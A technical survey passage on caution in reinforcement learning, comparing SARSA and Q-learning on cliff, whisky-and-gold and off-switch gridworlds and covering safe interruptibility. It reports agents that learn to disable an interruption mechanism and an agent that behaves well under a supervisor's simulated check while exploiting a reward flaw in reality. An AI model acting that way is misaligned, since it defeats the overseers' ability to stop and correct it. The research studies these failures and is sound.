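If the agent's random steps are the only danger, then losing the caution is correct, because at ε = 0 the detour prevents no harm. The optimal values still reflect dangers in the environment, such as wind, so an agent that converges to Q* still takes them into account.

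Losing this caution matters when errors appear that were absent during training. Suppose a worn motor sends the robot in a random direction on one step in a hundred. Along the edge, this has the same effect as exploring with ε = 0.01, and the robot falls on about 2.5% of its passes. A robot that had kept the detour from an earlier stage of training would almost never fall, but only because its old exploration rate happened to exceed the new fault rate.

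An agent whose exploration has decayed is also slow to respond to the change. Singh and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of decaying exploration, and *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) repeats the point in a discussion of Q-learning with neural networks. Allen suggests raising ε and the learning rate again if rewards stay low for a long time. On the cliff, however, the low rewards would come from falls, so the agent would start to relearn only after the damage had begun.

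These cases count against using the exploration rate as a measure of danger. Designers choose it to control how much the agent learns, and they have good reason to reduce it once the agent has learned enough. The chance of a broken motor doesn't fall on the same schedule. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) gives this danger its own parameter, κ. Its variant of Expected SARSA uses the target

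r + γ [(1 − κ) × the average of Q(s′,b) under the behaviour policy + κ × the lowest Q(s′,b)].

The proof that this rule converges to the ordinary optimal values requires both κ and the exploration rate to go to zero. If the designer holds κ fixed, the agent keeps valuing each state as if the worst action might follow. By the same first-order estimate as before, a κ of about 0.002 is enough to keep the agent on the higher route of the cliff grid after exploration has ended.

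## Acting well under random errors that never go away

Some agents never stop exploring. A designer may keep the exploration rate at 0.1 because the task might change, or because nobody knows a good schedule for lowering it. The agent's random steps are then a permanent danger, so it makes sense to compare the agent with others that take random steps just as often.

### The best policy among those that must explore

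Besides their theorem on decaying exploration, under which SARSA returns to the path along the cliff edge, Singh and colleagues proved a result for persistent exploration. It covers rules that rank the actions in a state by Q-value and give each rank a fixed probability, no higher than that of the rank above. The ε-greedy rule qualifies, but softmax with fixed settings doesn't, because its probabilities depend on the size of the gaps between the Q-values.

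Under such a rule, SARSA's Q-values converge to the only solution of

Q̄(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Σ T(rank of b in s′) Q̄(s′,b)

where R is the expected reward, T gives the probability for each rank, and the sums run over next states s′ and next actions b. Ranking the actions by Q̄ gives the highest expected return that any policy can achieve under the rule. The theorem needs a lookup table, a discount factor below 1 and the same conditions on the learning rate as before.

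The proof uses a second decision problem in which the agent ranks all the actions at each step. Its rewards and transitions are averages of the original ones, weighted by the probabilities in T. Each policy in this problem has the same value as the corresponding noisy policy in the original, so the best policy here corresponds to the best noisy policy there. The best ranking gives the highest probability to the action with the highest value, which is what SARSA does once its values have converged.

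Q-learning converges to Q*, but ranking actions by Q* is not always best for an agent that makes random moves. On the cliff grid at ε = 0.1, for example, an agent that uses this ranking stays on the edge route, which has a lower average return than the route farther from the cliff.

Singh and colleagues' theorem requires the learning rate to shrink towards zero, which they call "somewhat self-contradictory". In the limit, the agent still makes random moves that lower its reward, but it can no longer learn from what happens. A constant learning rate would let it respond to changes in the task, but its value estimates would keep fluctuating.

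With linear function approximation, SARSA can keep switching between policies. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) prove in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* that the weights still converge to a bounded region, though not necessarily to a point, if the algorithm keeps them within a set limit and the policy changes continuously with them. The region is small only if the rewards are not too large in magnitude, and a heavy penalty for a dangerous step makes that condition harder to meet. Earlier proofs of convergence to a point require the policy to respond very weakly to the estimated values, which, combined with a limit on the weights, can force the agent to act almost uniformly at random. So in tasks too large for a lookup table, these results don't guarantee that the agent will settle on the cautious route.

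### Folding the noise into the decision problem

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, define the goal directly. The agent follows its chosen policy with probability 1 − α and an exploration policy, such as picking uniformly at random, with probability α. The best chosen policy is the one that gives this mixture the highest expected return. (Their α is the exploration rate. They avoid ε because "ε-optimal" has another meaning in the field.)

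They solve this by folding the noise into a substitute decision problem:

r_α(s,a) = (1 − α) r(s,a) + α × the average reward of a random action in s

P_α(s′|s,a) = (1 − α) P(s′|s,a) + α × the average probability that a random action leads to s′

In an edge cell of the cliff grid, three of the four actions give a reward of −1 and the fourth gives −100, so a random action averages −25.75. At α = 0.1, choosing right has a substitute reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−25.75), or about −3.5. That choice leads to the next cell 92.5% of the time and back to the start 2.5% of the time. An agent that never explores in the substitute problem has the same expected return as the exploring agent in the original one. Q-learning on the substitute problem would therefore learn to avoid the edge, just as it would if wind sometimes pushed the agent off course.

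Shani and colleagues derive two learning rules from this. The "expected" rule is essentially Expected SARSA with a fixed exploration rate, and credits each outcome to the action the agent executed. The "surrogate" rule credits it to the action the agent had chosen before the random draw.

Suppose the agent chooses right in cell 5 and the random draw sends it down off the cliff. The expected version lowers only the value of going down. In its table form, the surrogate version lowers the values of all four choices, because the draw would have had the same result whatever the agent had chosen. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of choosing right drops from −7 to −60, and the next visit passes part of that loss back to cell 4. The loss spreads to earlier cells faster than in ordinary SARSA, but a single unlucky draw also distorts the values more. With a lookup table, both rules converge,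 and their final values lead to the same greedy actions.

### What one random action costs

A random action loses a lot of value in some states and almost none in others. Shani and colleagues measure this with a local loss, L(s), the optimal value of a state minus the value of taking one random action there and acting optimally afterwards.

Without discounting, the optimal value of cell 5 on the edge is −7. A random action there leads to a return of −7, −9, −9 or −113, which averages −34.5, so L is 27.5. In the cell directly above, the optimal value is −8 and a random action averages −9, so L is 1. The detour moves most of the agent's random steps from cells where each one loses about 27 points on average to cells where it loses about one.

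Shani and colleagues describe a large L(s) as the sign of an irreparable outcome, such as falling off a cliff. But L(s) measures reward, so its size depends on the penalty the designer sets. On the standard grid, a fall has a high L(s) even though the agent starts again afterward.

They use the largest local loss, L, to limit how far the exploring agent's value can fall below the optimal value of an agent that never errs:

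loss ≤ αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest error in the agent's estimates of the substitute problem's optimal values. The first term, the bias, is the loss from the random actions when the estimates are perfect. The second, the sensitivity, is the loss from choosing actions using imperfect estimates.

On the cliff grid with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, L is about 28.5, so the bias term is about 285 points. The actual loss from the start is about 8 points. The bound is loose here because it counts the worst cell's loss at every step, while a cautious agent spends little time in such cells. Shani and colleagues give small examples in which each term is exact. An estimation error of one point adds as much as 178 points to the bound, compared with 198 at α = 0, because a faulty estimate doesn't affect the steps the agent takes at random. This is a modest advantage for an agent that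 incurs the loss from those steps anyway.

If the exploration rate varies between states, the bias depends on the largest product α(s)L(s). A designer who knows where random actions are harmful can therefore lower the rate there and keep it high elsewhere.

### When the caution keeps the agent from its goal

At a high enough exploration rate, the best policy may be to give up on the task. For the robot in the doorway, stepping onto the landing has a value of 8 − 27ε, because the chance of a random step down the stairs is ε/2. Waiting forever gives a reward of −1 per step, for a discounted total of −10 with γ = 0.9. Above ε = 2/3, a SARSA robot with accurate values waits in the doorway and reaches the landing only through a random step.

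Shani and colleagues built a cliff task in which this happens at a lower rate. In their 4-by-12 grid, a wall with a narrow passage separates the near side from the far side. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal on the far side and loses 1 point for a fall, which ends the episode. A few cells on the near side give tiny rewards totaling at most 0.01. An exploration rate of 0.1 gave poor results because learning to get through the passage takes a lot of exploration. They raised the rate to 0.3, at which the best policy for an agent that must keep exploring is to stay on the near side.

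Over 2,000 runs, both exploration-conscious rules improved faster than Q-learning. The researchers then lowered the exploration rate to 0.1 in the passage and the two cells around it, keeping it at 0.3 elsewhere. This improved both rules' results by reducing their bias. It didn't help Q-learning, whose update doesn't depend on the exploration rate.

This change can increase reward without reducing accidents. Suppose the designer of the standard cliff task lowers the rate of random actions to 0.005 in the ten edge cells and keeps it at 0.1 elsewhere. Each step along the edge is then safe enough that the edge becomes the better route, and a SARSA agent falls from it on about 1.2% of passes. With a rate of 0.1 everywhere, the agent would have taken the higher route and fallen on about 0.7%.

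### Turning the noise off after training

Shani and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under ε-greedy noise does at least as well when the designer switches the noise off after training. By the agent's learned values, the greedy action in each state is at least as good as the average random action. Replacing a random action with the greedy one therefore never lowers the expected return, and any gains accumulate when this is done at every step.

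This guarantees an improvement over the same policy with noise, but the result can still be far from the best noise-free policy. On the cliff, the agent keeps taking two extra steps that no longer prevent any falls. A more extreme case is the doorway robot, whose expected return is about −13 at ε = 0.8. Without the noise, it waits forever and gets −10, although going to the dock would now return 8.

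Nor does less noise always mean more reward. In a counterexample from the same paper, the exploration policy always takes one particular action. The agent can go to a safe state worth 0.8 or to a state worth 1 minus the exploration rate. At a rate of 0.25, the risky state is worth only 0.75, so the agent learns to choose the safe one. If the rate then drops to 0.1, the agent still chooses the safe state but strays into the other one 10% of the time, and that state is now worth 0.9. Its average is 0.81, compared with 0.80 when it never strays. (One more step of discounting applies equally to both figures.)

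Turning off Gaussian exploration noise can make a policy worse. Agents with continuous actions, such as the force applied to a joint, often explore by adding this noise, a random error drawn from a bell curve, to the chosen action. Shani and colleagues give a one-state example in which the reward has two peaks, near −1 and +1, with a dip at 0. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best action to aim for is 0, because the errors often carry the action towards one of the peaks. The expected reward is then just over 0.23. Without noise, the agent takes action 0 every time and receives less than 0.21. Unlike an agent with ε-greedy noise, this agent compared only the noisy results of aiming at each action, not the actions themselves.

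*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the expected return lost by training a policy with noise and then deploying it without noise. The paper studies policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly to increase the expected return. If the agent has found the best policy under the noise, removing the noise leaves its expected return below that of the best noise-free policy by at most an amount proportional to the noise's standard deviation. The paper also gives an example in which the loss is proportional to the standard deviation, so only the constant in the bound could improve. Less noise gives a better deployed policy but can make learning much slower.

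Their bound requires the return to change gradually as the actions change. Near a sharp edge, where a slightly longer movement means a fall, the bound's constant may be so large that the bound is of little use. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to tasks with constraints. Under its assumptions, enough training ensures that the deployed policy is close to optimal and meets the constraints. This guarantee doesn't rule out violations during training.

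### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Shani and colleagues also tested their rules with neural networks. They chose five Atari games in which one wrong action can suddenly end the episode, like a step off a cliff. The baseline was Double DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning. The exploration rate was 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing. Each cell gives the training score followed by the test score.

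| Game | Double DQN | Expected version | Surrogate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 / 402 | 356 / 390 | 357 / 392 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 / −37 | −35 / −19 | −8 / −3 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 / 1,720 | 794 / 1,638 | 1,908 / 2,686 |
| Qbert | 13,221 / 15,627 | 13,431 / 15,780 | 14,240 / 16,082 |
| Riverraid | 8,602 / 9,049 | 8,811 / 9,491 | 11,476 / 12,846 |

The expected version, which is closer to Expected SARSA, gained little. During training, its 90% confidence intervals overlapped the baseline's in four games, and it did clearly worse in Frostbite. The surrogate version did much better in Frostbite and Riverraid. Both versions scored slightly below the baseline in the Breakout test, and Shani and colleagues accept that accounting for exploration can hurt in games that demand precise play.

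These results are weak evidence for the caution itself. In theory, both versions lead to the same greedy policy, so a difference as large as 794 against 1,908 must come from how well the networks learned. The surrogate version tested was also simplified and had no convergence proof. The agents also had little exploration to be cautious about, since only one action in a hundred was drawn at random.

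The second set of tests used six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with Gaussian noise and ten runs per task. The baseline was DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions. Both versions had higher average training scores than the baseline on all six tasks, though on Hopper the expected version led by only two points. Every score also rose when the noise was off, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

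On two of the tasks, the surrogate version had a clear advantage only with noise. On the inverted pendulum, it scored 998 to the baseline's 694 in training, but 1,000 to 999 in the test without noise. On Hopper, it led by 2,566 to 1,864 in training but trailed by 3,037 to 3,099 in the test. The baseline had learned about equally good actions but coped less well with random errors. On HalfCheetah, however, the surrogate version kept a large lead in the test, 4,579 to 2,729.

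All of these results measure reward, and the researchers did not count falls, collisions or other harmful events. A higher score may reflect fewer accidents, but it may also come from faster movement or more points between accidents.

### Errors that don't come from exploration

A robot may also fail to carry out the action it has chosen. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) lists actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure as causes. If such faults occur often enough during training and the robot records the action it intended, Q-learning takes them into account as it does wind.

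The exploration-conscious criterion is more useful for faults that are rare in training or begin after it. For the worn motor that fails on one step in a hundred, a designer could keep α at 0.01 in the update after exploration ends, which is just enough to keep the robot on the higher route. But the designer must guess how often the fault will occur and which way it will push the robot.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, assume the worst instead of guessing the direction. In one version, an adversary takes over with probability α and picks the most damaging action, as in a sudden push. Like the fixed κ described earlier, this makes the detour on the cliff worthwhile at about a quarter of the error rate that random errors would require. In the other version, the adversary adds a disturbance at every step, much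 as extra weight would. In MuJoCo tests, the resulting policies withstood sudden disturbances and changes in the robot's mass, and they often performed better even without disturbances. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also studies added disturbances, with a fixed limit on their size.

Errors in the value estimates are a different problem. A rule that always takes the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high, and then passes the error on to earlier states. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't try those actions to correct the error.

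Morad, Blumenkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation*, chose a form of Expected SARSA for this reason. They trained teams of small wheeled robots to follow commands such as "navigate to the left edge", using data from a single robot that took one random action per second for 90 minutes. They combined its recorded movements to represent several robots at once and calculated which combinations would have been collisions, so no robots had to collide with each other to produce the training data.

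The study compared four update rules. "Max Q" is ordinary Q-learning. "Mean Q" averages the next values over all nine actions, as if the robot would always act at random, and "Soft Q" gives more weight to actions with higher values. The fourth, conservative Q-learning, lowers value estimates that the data doesn't support. In simulation, Mean Q and Soft Q brought the robots closer to their goals with fewer collisions than the other two.

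The researchers then ran the policies on real robots, which nearly always took the action with the highest value. A task counted as solved if the robots' average distance from their goals fell below 25 centimetres.

| Rule and team | Commands seen in training | New commands |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Q, three robots | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Soft Q, three robots | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Soft Q, five robots | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

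Robots trained with the averaging rules had no collisions in 40 minutes with three robots and two minor scrapes in 20 minutes with five. Robots trained with Max Q or conservative Q-learning also avoided collisions, but by moving to the edge of the arena and staying there whatever the command. The main advantage of the averaging rules on the real robots was therefore that the robots could do the task.

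Q-learning falls off the cliff because of its random moves, and it would still fall if its value estimates were perfect. Morad and colleagues, who cite the cliff grid in support of their choice, instead attribute Q-learning's poorer results there to imperfect estimates. Their robots made hardly any random moves after training, so the benefit probably came from averaging out errors in the estimates. The good results with Mean Q also don't show that valuing actions as if ε were 1 is generally wise, since the doorway robot would never choose to step onto the landing if it valued actions that way. The navigation task rewarded all progress towards the goal, which may explain why the robots still reached it under such a pessimistic assumption.

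## When the agent's behaviour is changed by its own acts or from outside

In the tasks so far, the designer or a fault determined how often the agent moved at random. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent can raise its own exploration rate by drinking whisky. SARSA learns to avoid the whisky and Q-learning does not, and in theory this difference remains when ordinary exploration decays. However, an agent that accounts for changes to its behaviour may also learn to stop people from interrupting it.

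### The whisky and gold grid

```
.  A  W  .  .  G
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

The grid is six cells wide and three high, and the agent starts at A. It loses one point per step and earns 50 points for reaching the gold (G). The episode ends when it reaches the gold or after 100 steps. The first visit to the whisky (W) earns 5 points and raises the exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the episode. The agent can observe whether it has drunk, so it can learn separate values for the cells before and after drinking.

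The straight route through the whisky takes four steps and the detour takes six. If drinking had no effect on the agent's moves, the straight route would earn 51 points and the detour 44.

Q-learning values the straight route at the full 51, before discounting. Its target for stepping onto the whisky uses the highest action value in the next state, as if the agent will then walk directly to the gold in three more steps. The agent actually staggers around the grid, but each update along the way also uses the value of the best next action, so the staggering never lowers the value of stepping onto the whisky.

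SARSA's targets use the actions that follow, and after drinking nine in ten of them are random picks. From the whisky cell, such an agent needs about 32 more steps on average to reach the gold, even if all its greedy moves are correct. (This calculation ignores the 100-step limit.)

| Value of the first move | Onto the whisky | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the best action always follows | 51 | 44 |
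| Counting random moves, with a rate of 0.2 before drinking | about 22 | just over 40 |

For an agent that never explored while sober, drinking would be worthwhile only if it then reached the gold in fewer than ten more steps.

On the cliff grid, SARSA's detour became unnecessary as the exploration rate approached zero. In the whisky environment, drinking the whisky raises the exploration rate to 0.9 even if the designer has set the ordinary rate to zero. A SARSA agent with accurate values therefore keeps walking around the whisky, however little it otherwise explores.

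### The 2017 test

Leike and colleagues tested this with Rainbow, a neural-network agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning. They trained one version with its usual Q-learning update and another with a SARSA update. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units. They fixed the exploration rate at 0.2 until the agent drank, whereas on most of their grids they lowered it gradually from 1 to 0.01. They trained each version for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs.

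The Q-learning version learned to drink the whisky and earned less reward, while the SARSA version learned to avoid it. Only the update rule differed, so this is good evidence that the rule caused the difference. The discarded runs weaken this evidence a little, because SARSA agents that drank would have scored badly, and a few could have been among those discarded.

They also found that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky without a SARSA update if it used three-step returns. A three-step target adds up the rewards from three actual steps before it assumes that the best action follows:

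r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ × the highest Q-value in the state reached after three steps

If the first of the three steps is onto the whisky, the other two are mostly random. The target then uses the value estimate of the state the agent has reached, so the random steps partly lower the estimated value of drinking. Leike and colleagues call this "partial on-policy behavior" and used one-step returns in the main test to exclude it.

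The test measures what the agents learned to do after many episodes. At ε = 0.2, even an agent that tries to avoid the whisky drinks it by accident in about one episode in ten, then starts the next episode sober. SARSA needs such experiences to learn what drinking leads to, so the result doesn't show that it would have avoided the whisky before ever drinking it.

Nine years later, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report average scores on this grid of 43.81 for GPT-4.1-mini, 47.87 for GPT-5-mini, 45.06 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct and 44.17 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. (Walking around the whisky earns at most 44, so the three higher averages must include episodes in which the model drank. Leike and colleagues' code leaves the random moves to the agent's own program, so without an added program the whisky has no effect on a language model's moves.)

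### Learning from modified actions

Drinking is one of many ways in which an agent can end up taking actions it didn't choose. A motor can fail, a safety filter can block a move, or a supervisor can take over. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe all of these with one model, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary decision process:

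P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π

In an ordinary decision process, this is the probability that π gives to a. In the modified version it can be anything, and it can depend on the whole policy as well as on the action chosen in the current state. For example, a supervisor might inspect how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act.

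SARSA can be extended to this setting in two ways, because the next action the agent executes may differ from the one its policy would choose. Langlois and Everitt call the version that updates with the executed action Empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa updates with an action drawn from the agent's policy only for the update.

| Learner | What it uses to value the future | Response to modified actions |
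|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest value in the next state | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action executed | Accounts for them in later steps only |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of a whole policy | Accounts for them fully |

The proof for Q-learning relies on its update rule, which uses the outcome of the executed action, regardless of who chose it, and the maximum value over next actions. P_A therefore doesn't appear in the equation that the final values must satisfy, so the solution is Q*, the optimal values of the task without modifications. With suitable learning rates, Q-learning converges to Q* if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Exploration alone can't guarantee this condition, because a supervisor who always blocks an action also prevents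 the agent from learning its value.

Virtual Sarsa converges to Q* under the same conditions, provided its policy becomes greedy in the limit. Although it is on-policy, it ignores modifications as Q-learning does. Leike and colleagues attributed their whisky result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt show that the result depends more precisely on which next action the update uses.

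Empirical Sarsa learns the true value of each executed action, given that later actions may be modified, but it chooses its current action as though that action will certainly be carried out. A test with a single decision isolates this error. Three actions earn 1, 0 and −1 points, and the modification favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both forms of SARSA settled on the first action. The modification then almost always replaced it, and they averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn more, gave the third action the most weight and averaged 0.55.

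Empirical Sarsa may also have no solution to converge to. Suppose one action ends the task with 2 points, another ends it with −2, and a third earns 1 point and offers the same choice again. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes the first action values the third at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it should switch to the third. But if the agent always chooses the third action, the modification replaces that action with the second. The third action's value then falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the agent should switch back to the first. So no policy in this task is greedy with respect to its own values. Langlois and Everitt prove that Empirical Sarsa converges when a solution exists, again assuming enough exploration and a policy that becomes greedy.

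### A supervisor who checks the policy

A larger experiment shows why accounting for modifications isn't always desirable. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the option it didn't choose. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the agent exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor forces it to abort, which earns −3 points.

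Langlois and Everitt trained each learner 100 times, and every run of a given learner produced the same policy. The last column follows from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance of getting the other option.

| Learner | Choice | Action in simulation | Intended action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
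| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay where nobody checks it. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, so it passes the check every time.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of these learners for the supervisor, although they earn the least reward. Their attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious, so a person can find the flaw and correct the reward. This argument depends on the supervisor catching every attempt, as it does here. If the check sometimes failed, an agent that ignored it would still try to exploit the flaw and could succeed.

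### Human interruption as a loss

An emergency stop also replaces the agent's action with another. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, going outside looks less rewarding than the designer intended, and it may learn to stay indoors. A robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do that instead.

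They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

INT(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

Here I(s) indicates whether someone or something calls for an interruption in state s, π_INT is the policy imposed during the interruption, such as stepping back from a cliff, and θ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, even though it is interrupted while learning. This must hold for every choice of I and π_INT, with θ rising to 1 over time.

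Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property in a finite decision process, under much the same conditions as SARSA's convergence theorem. Exploration must fade over time, but the interrupted agent must still try every action infinitely often. One schedule they give that works sets the exploration rate to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n at the n-th visit to a state, with c and c′ between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is then at least cc′/n, and these chances add up to infinity.

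This guarantee weakens the protection that interruptions provide. With c′ = 1, one interruption in ten fails to take effect at the 100th visit to a state, and one in a hundred still fails at the 10,000th. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the same reason for the limit: an agent that could be interrupted all the time might never learn the optimal policy.

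The slower decay also increases training harm where nobody interrupts. With c = 1, an agent that visits an edge cell of the cliff grid a million times would take about 500 random steps down, compared with 3.6 under the 1/n schedule. (A designer could keep the faster schedule in states where interruptions never occur.)

An example with two states and γ = 0.5 shows that SARSA isn't safely interruptible. In the first state, the agent can stay for 0.9 points or move to the second state for 1 point. In the second state, it can earn another point, but an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0.

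| Policy from the first state | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Move on, with no interruptions | 2 |
| Move on, with interruptions at least half the time | at most 1.75 |
| Always stay | 1.8 |

SARSA learns the value of the interrupted behaviour, so it gives staying a higher value, which keeps the agent out of the state where interruptions happen. Q-learning still values moving on at 2. SARSA avoids the whisky for the same reason. In both cases, something replaces the agent's later actions with worse ones, and SARSA includes the loss in the value of the step that leads to the replacement.

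Leike and colleagues observed a similar difference in a gridworld where the agent could disable its interruption mechanism. An on-policy learner disabled it, while the Q-learning version of Rainbow did not. The on-policy learner used a policy-gradient method rather than SARSA, so this comparison is less direct than the one with whisky. To make Rainbow ignore interruptions, the researchers also had to update it using the executed action instead of the one it had proposed.

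Safe Sarsa repairs SARSA with a small change. The target remains r + γQ(s′,a′), but a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption makes the agent take a different action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible under conditions like those for Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa applies the same idea to modifications of any kind.

Safe interruptibility is guaranteed only in the limit, so interruptions can still bias the agent's choices early in training. It also doesn't make the agent cooperative. An indifferent agent has no incentive to disable a stop button or to keep it working.

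### Can one learner have both properties?

Langlois and Everitt tested all four learners on the off-switch grid and a smaller version of the whisky grid, and none did what the designer wanted on both.

| Learner | Avoids the whisky | Leaves the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

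The smaller grid has only two rows of four cells, where random moves cause less delay, so the moves after drinking were biased away from the gold. The main text and the appendix differ on whether there were 15 runs or 10, and on how long the runs were. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off-switch grid is less stable than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies under a constant learning rate.

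They point out that a designer can get both behaviours by choosing which action the agent records. If a drunk agent records the action it chose, as in the surrogate rule of Shani and colleagues, Q-learning treats the random picks as part of the environment, like wind, and avoids the whisky. For interruptions, the designer records the executed action instead, and Q-learning continues to ignore the interruptions. This works only if the modification depends only on the state and the agent's choice there, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

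Safe Sarsa may offer another solution for the original whisky grid, where drinking changes the agent's own exploration rate. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the random moves come from outside. If Safe Sarsa draws the next action at the agent's current exploration rate, nine in ten draws after drinking are random, so it rates drinking about as badly as ordinary SARSA does. The draws still leave out interruptions, because those aren't part of the agent's own policy. The same agent would also keep away from the cliff edge while its exploration rate is high enough. Neither paper tests this combination, and Safe Sarsa's convergence proof doesn't cover it, because exploration after drinking never fades.

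On-policy caution and indifference to interruption are therefore compatible when the random errors come from the agent's own policy and the interruptions come from outside. Faults are harder to classify because a worn motor and an emergency stop both make the robot do something it didn't choose, and both can reduce its reward. The robot can't tell from its reward which of them it should try to avoid. If the designer treats the motor fault like an interruption, the robot will walk along the cliff edge as though its motor were sound. Treating the emergency stop like a fault gives the robot a reason to avoid the places where people use the stop.

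## Harm that must be avoided the first time, and the island test

SARSA learned to avoid the whisky from accidents that did little harm, because the agent began each new episode sober. If an accident destroys the agent or does permanent damage, the agent has no next episode in which to use what it learned.

### The table before the first fall

Suppose a SARSA agent starts on the cliff grid with every Q-value at zero and a learning rate of 0.5. In the start cell it can move up, bump into the wall to the left or below, or step right off the cliff. Because all four actions have the same value, the agent can't tell which one is dangerous. If it steps right, it loses 100 points and returns to the start, where its next action also has a value of 0. The target is therefore −100, and the Q-value for stepping right drops from 0 to −50. That action now has a lower value than the others, but only because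 the agent fell. A learning rate of 1 would lower the value to −100, but only after the same fall.

A table of zeros also makes untried steps look better than tried ones, as in the earlier count of falls, so the agent falls no later than its fourth greedy choice in the start cell. That fall changes only one entry. The downward steps from the ten edge cells stay at 0, so an agent that makes four greedy choices in each of those cells will fall once from each. Q-learning starts with the same table and falls just as early.

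Low starting values don't solve the problem, because they discourage useful untried actions as much as dangerous ones. With γ = 0.9 and every entry at −200, the agent still has a one in four chance of stepping off the cliff on its first action, because all the entries are equal. If it bumps into the left wall instead, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−200) = −181, and that entry rises to −190.5. Bumping into the wall now has the highest value in the table, so the agent keeps doing it. At ε = 0.1, it still steps off the cliff at random about once in 40 steps.

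No other update rule could do better with the same information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that staying put earns 0.5 points per step, and one untried action leads permanently either to a place that earns 1 point per step or to a place that earns nothing. The agent has T steps and tries the action after t of them.

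| World | Best choice | Reward lost by trying after t steps |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Try at once | 0.5t |
| Hell | Never try | 0.5(T − t) |

The two losses add up to 0.5T whatever t is, and also if the agent never tries the action. In at least one of the two worlds, the agent therefore loses at least a quarter of a point per step on average, however long it runs. Until it takes the action, both worlds give it the same experience, so the result holds whether the agent learns on-policy or off-policy.

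*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that current algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them, although "some mistakes must be avoided without any training examples". For example, a robot that drives off a real cliff may be too damaged to learn from the mistake.

### Reachability and resets

Singh and colleagues' theorem on decaying exploration requires that every state stay reachable and that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent fall breaks both conditions, but it doesn't break the GLIE condition, which applies only to states the agent visits infinitely often. After the fall, the agent stays in one state at the bottom of the cliff forever, so actions it never tried in other states don't violate the condition.

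Some other guarantees have a similar loophole. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out, researchers sometimes judge an agent only by how well it does from its current position, ignoring its earlier errors. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as successful, because no action there is better than any other. By the same measure, a robotic vehicle that crashed could still score well if it drove very well afterwards.

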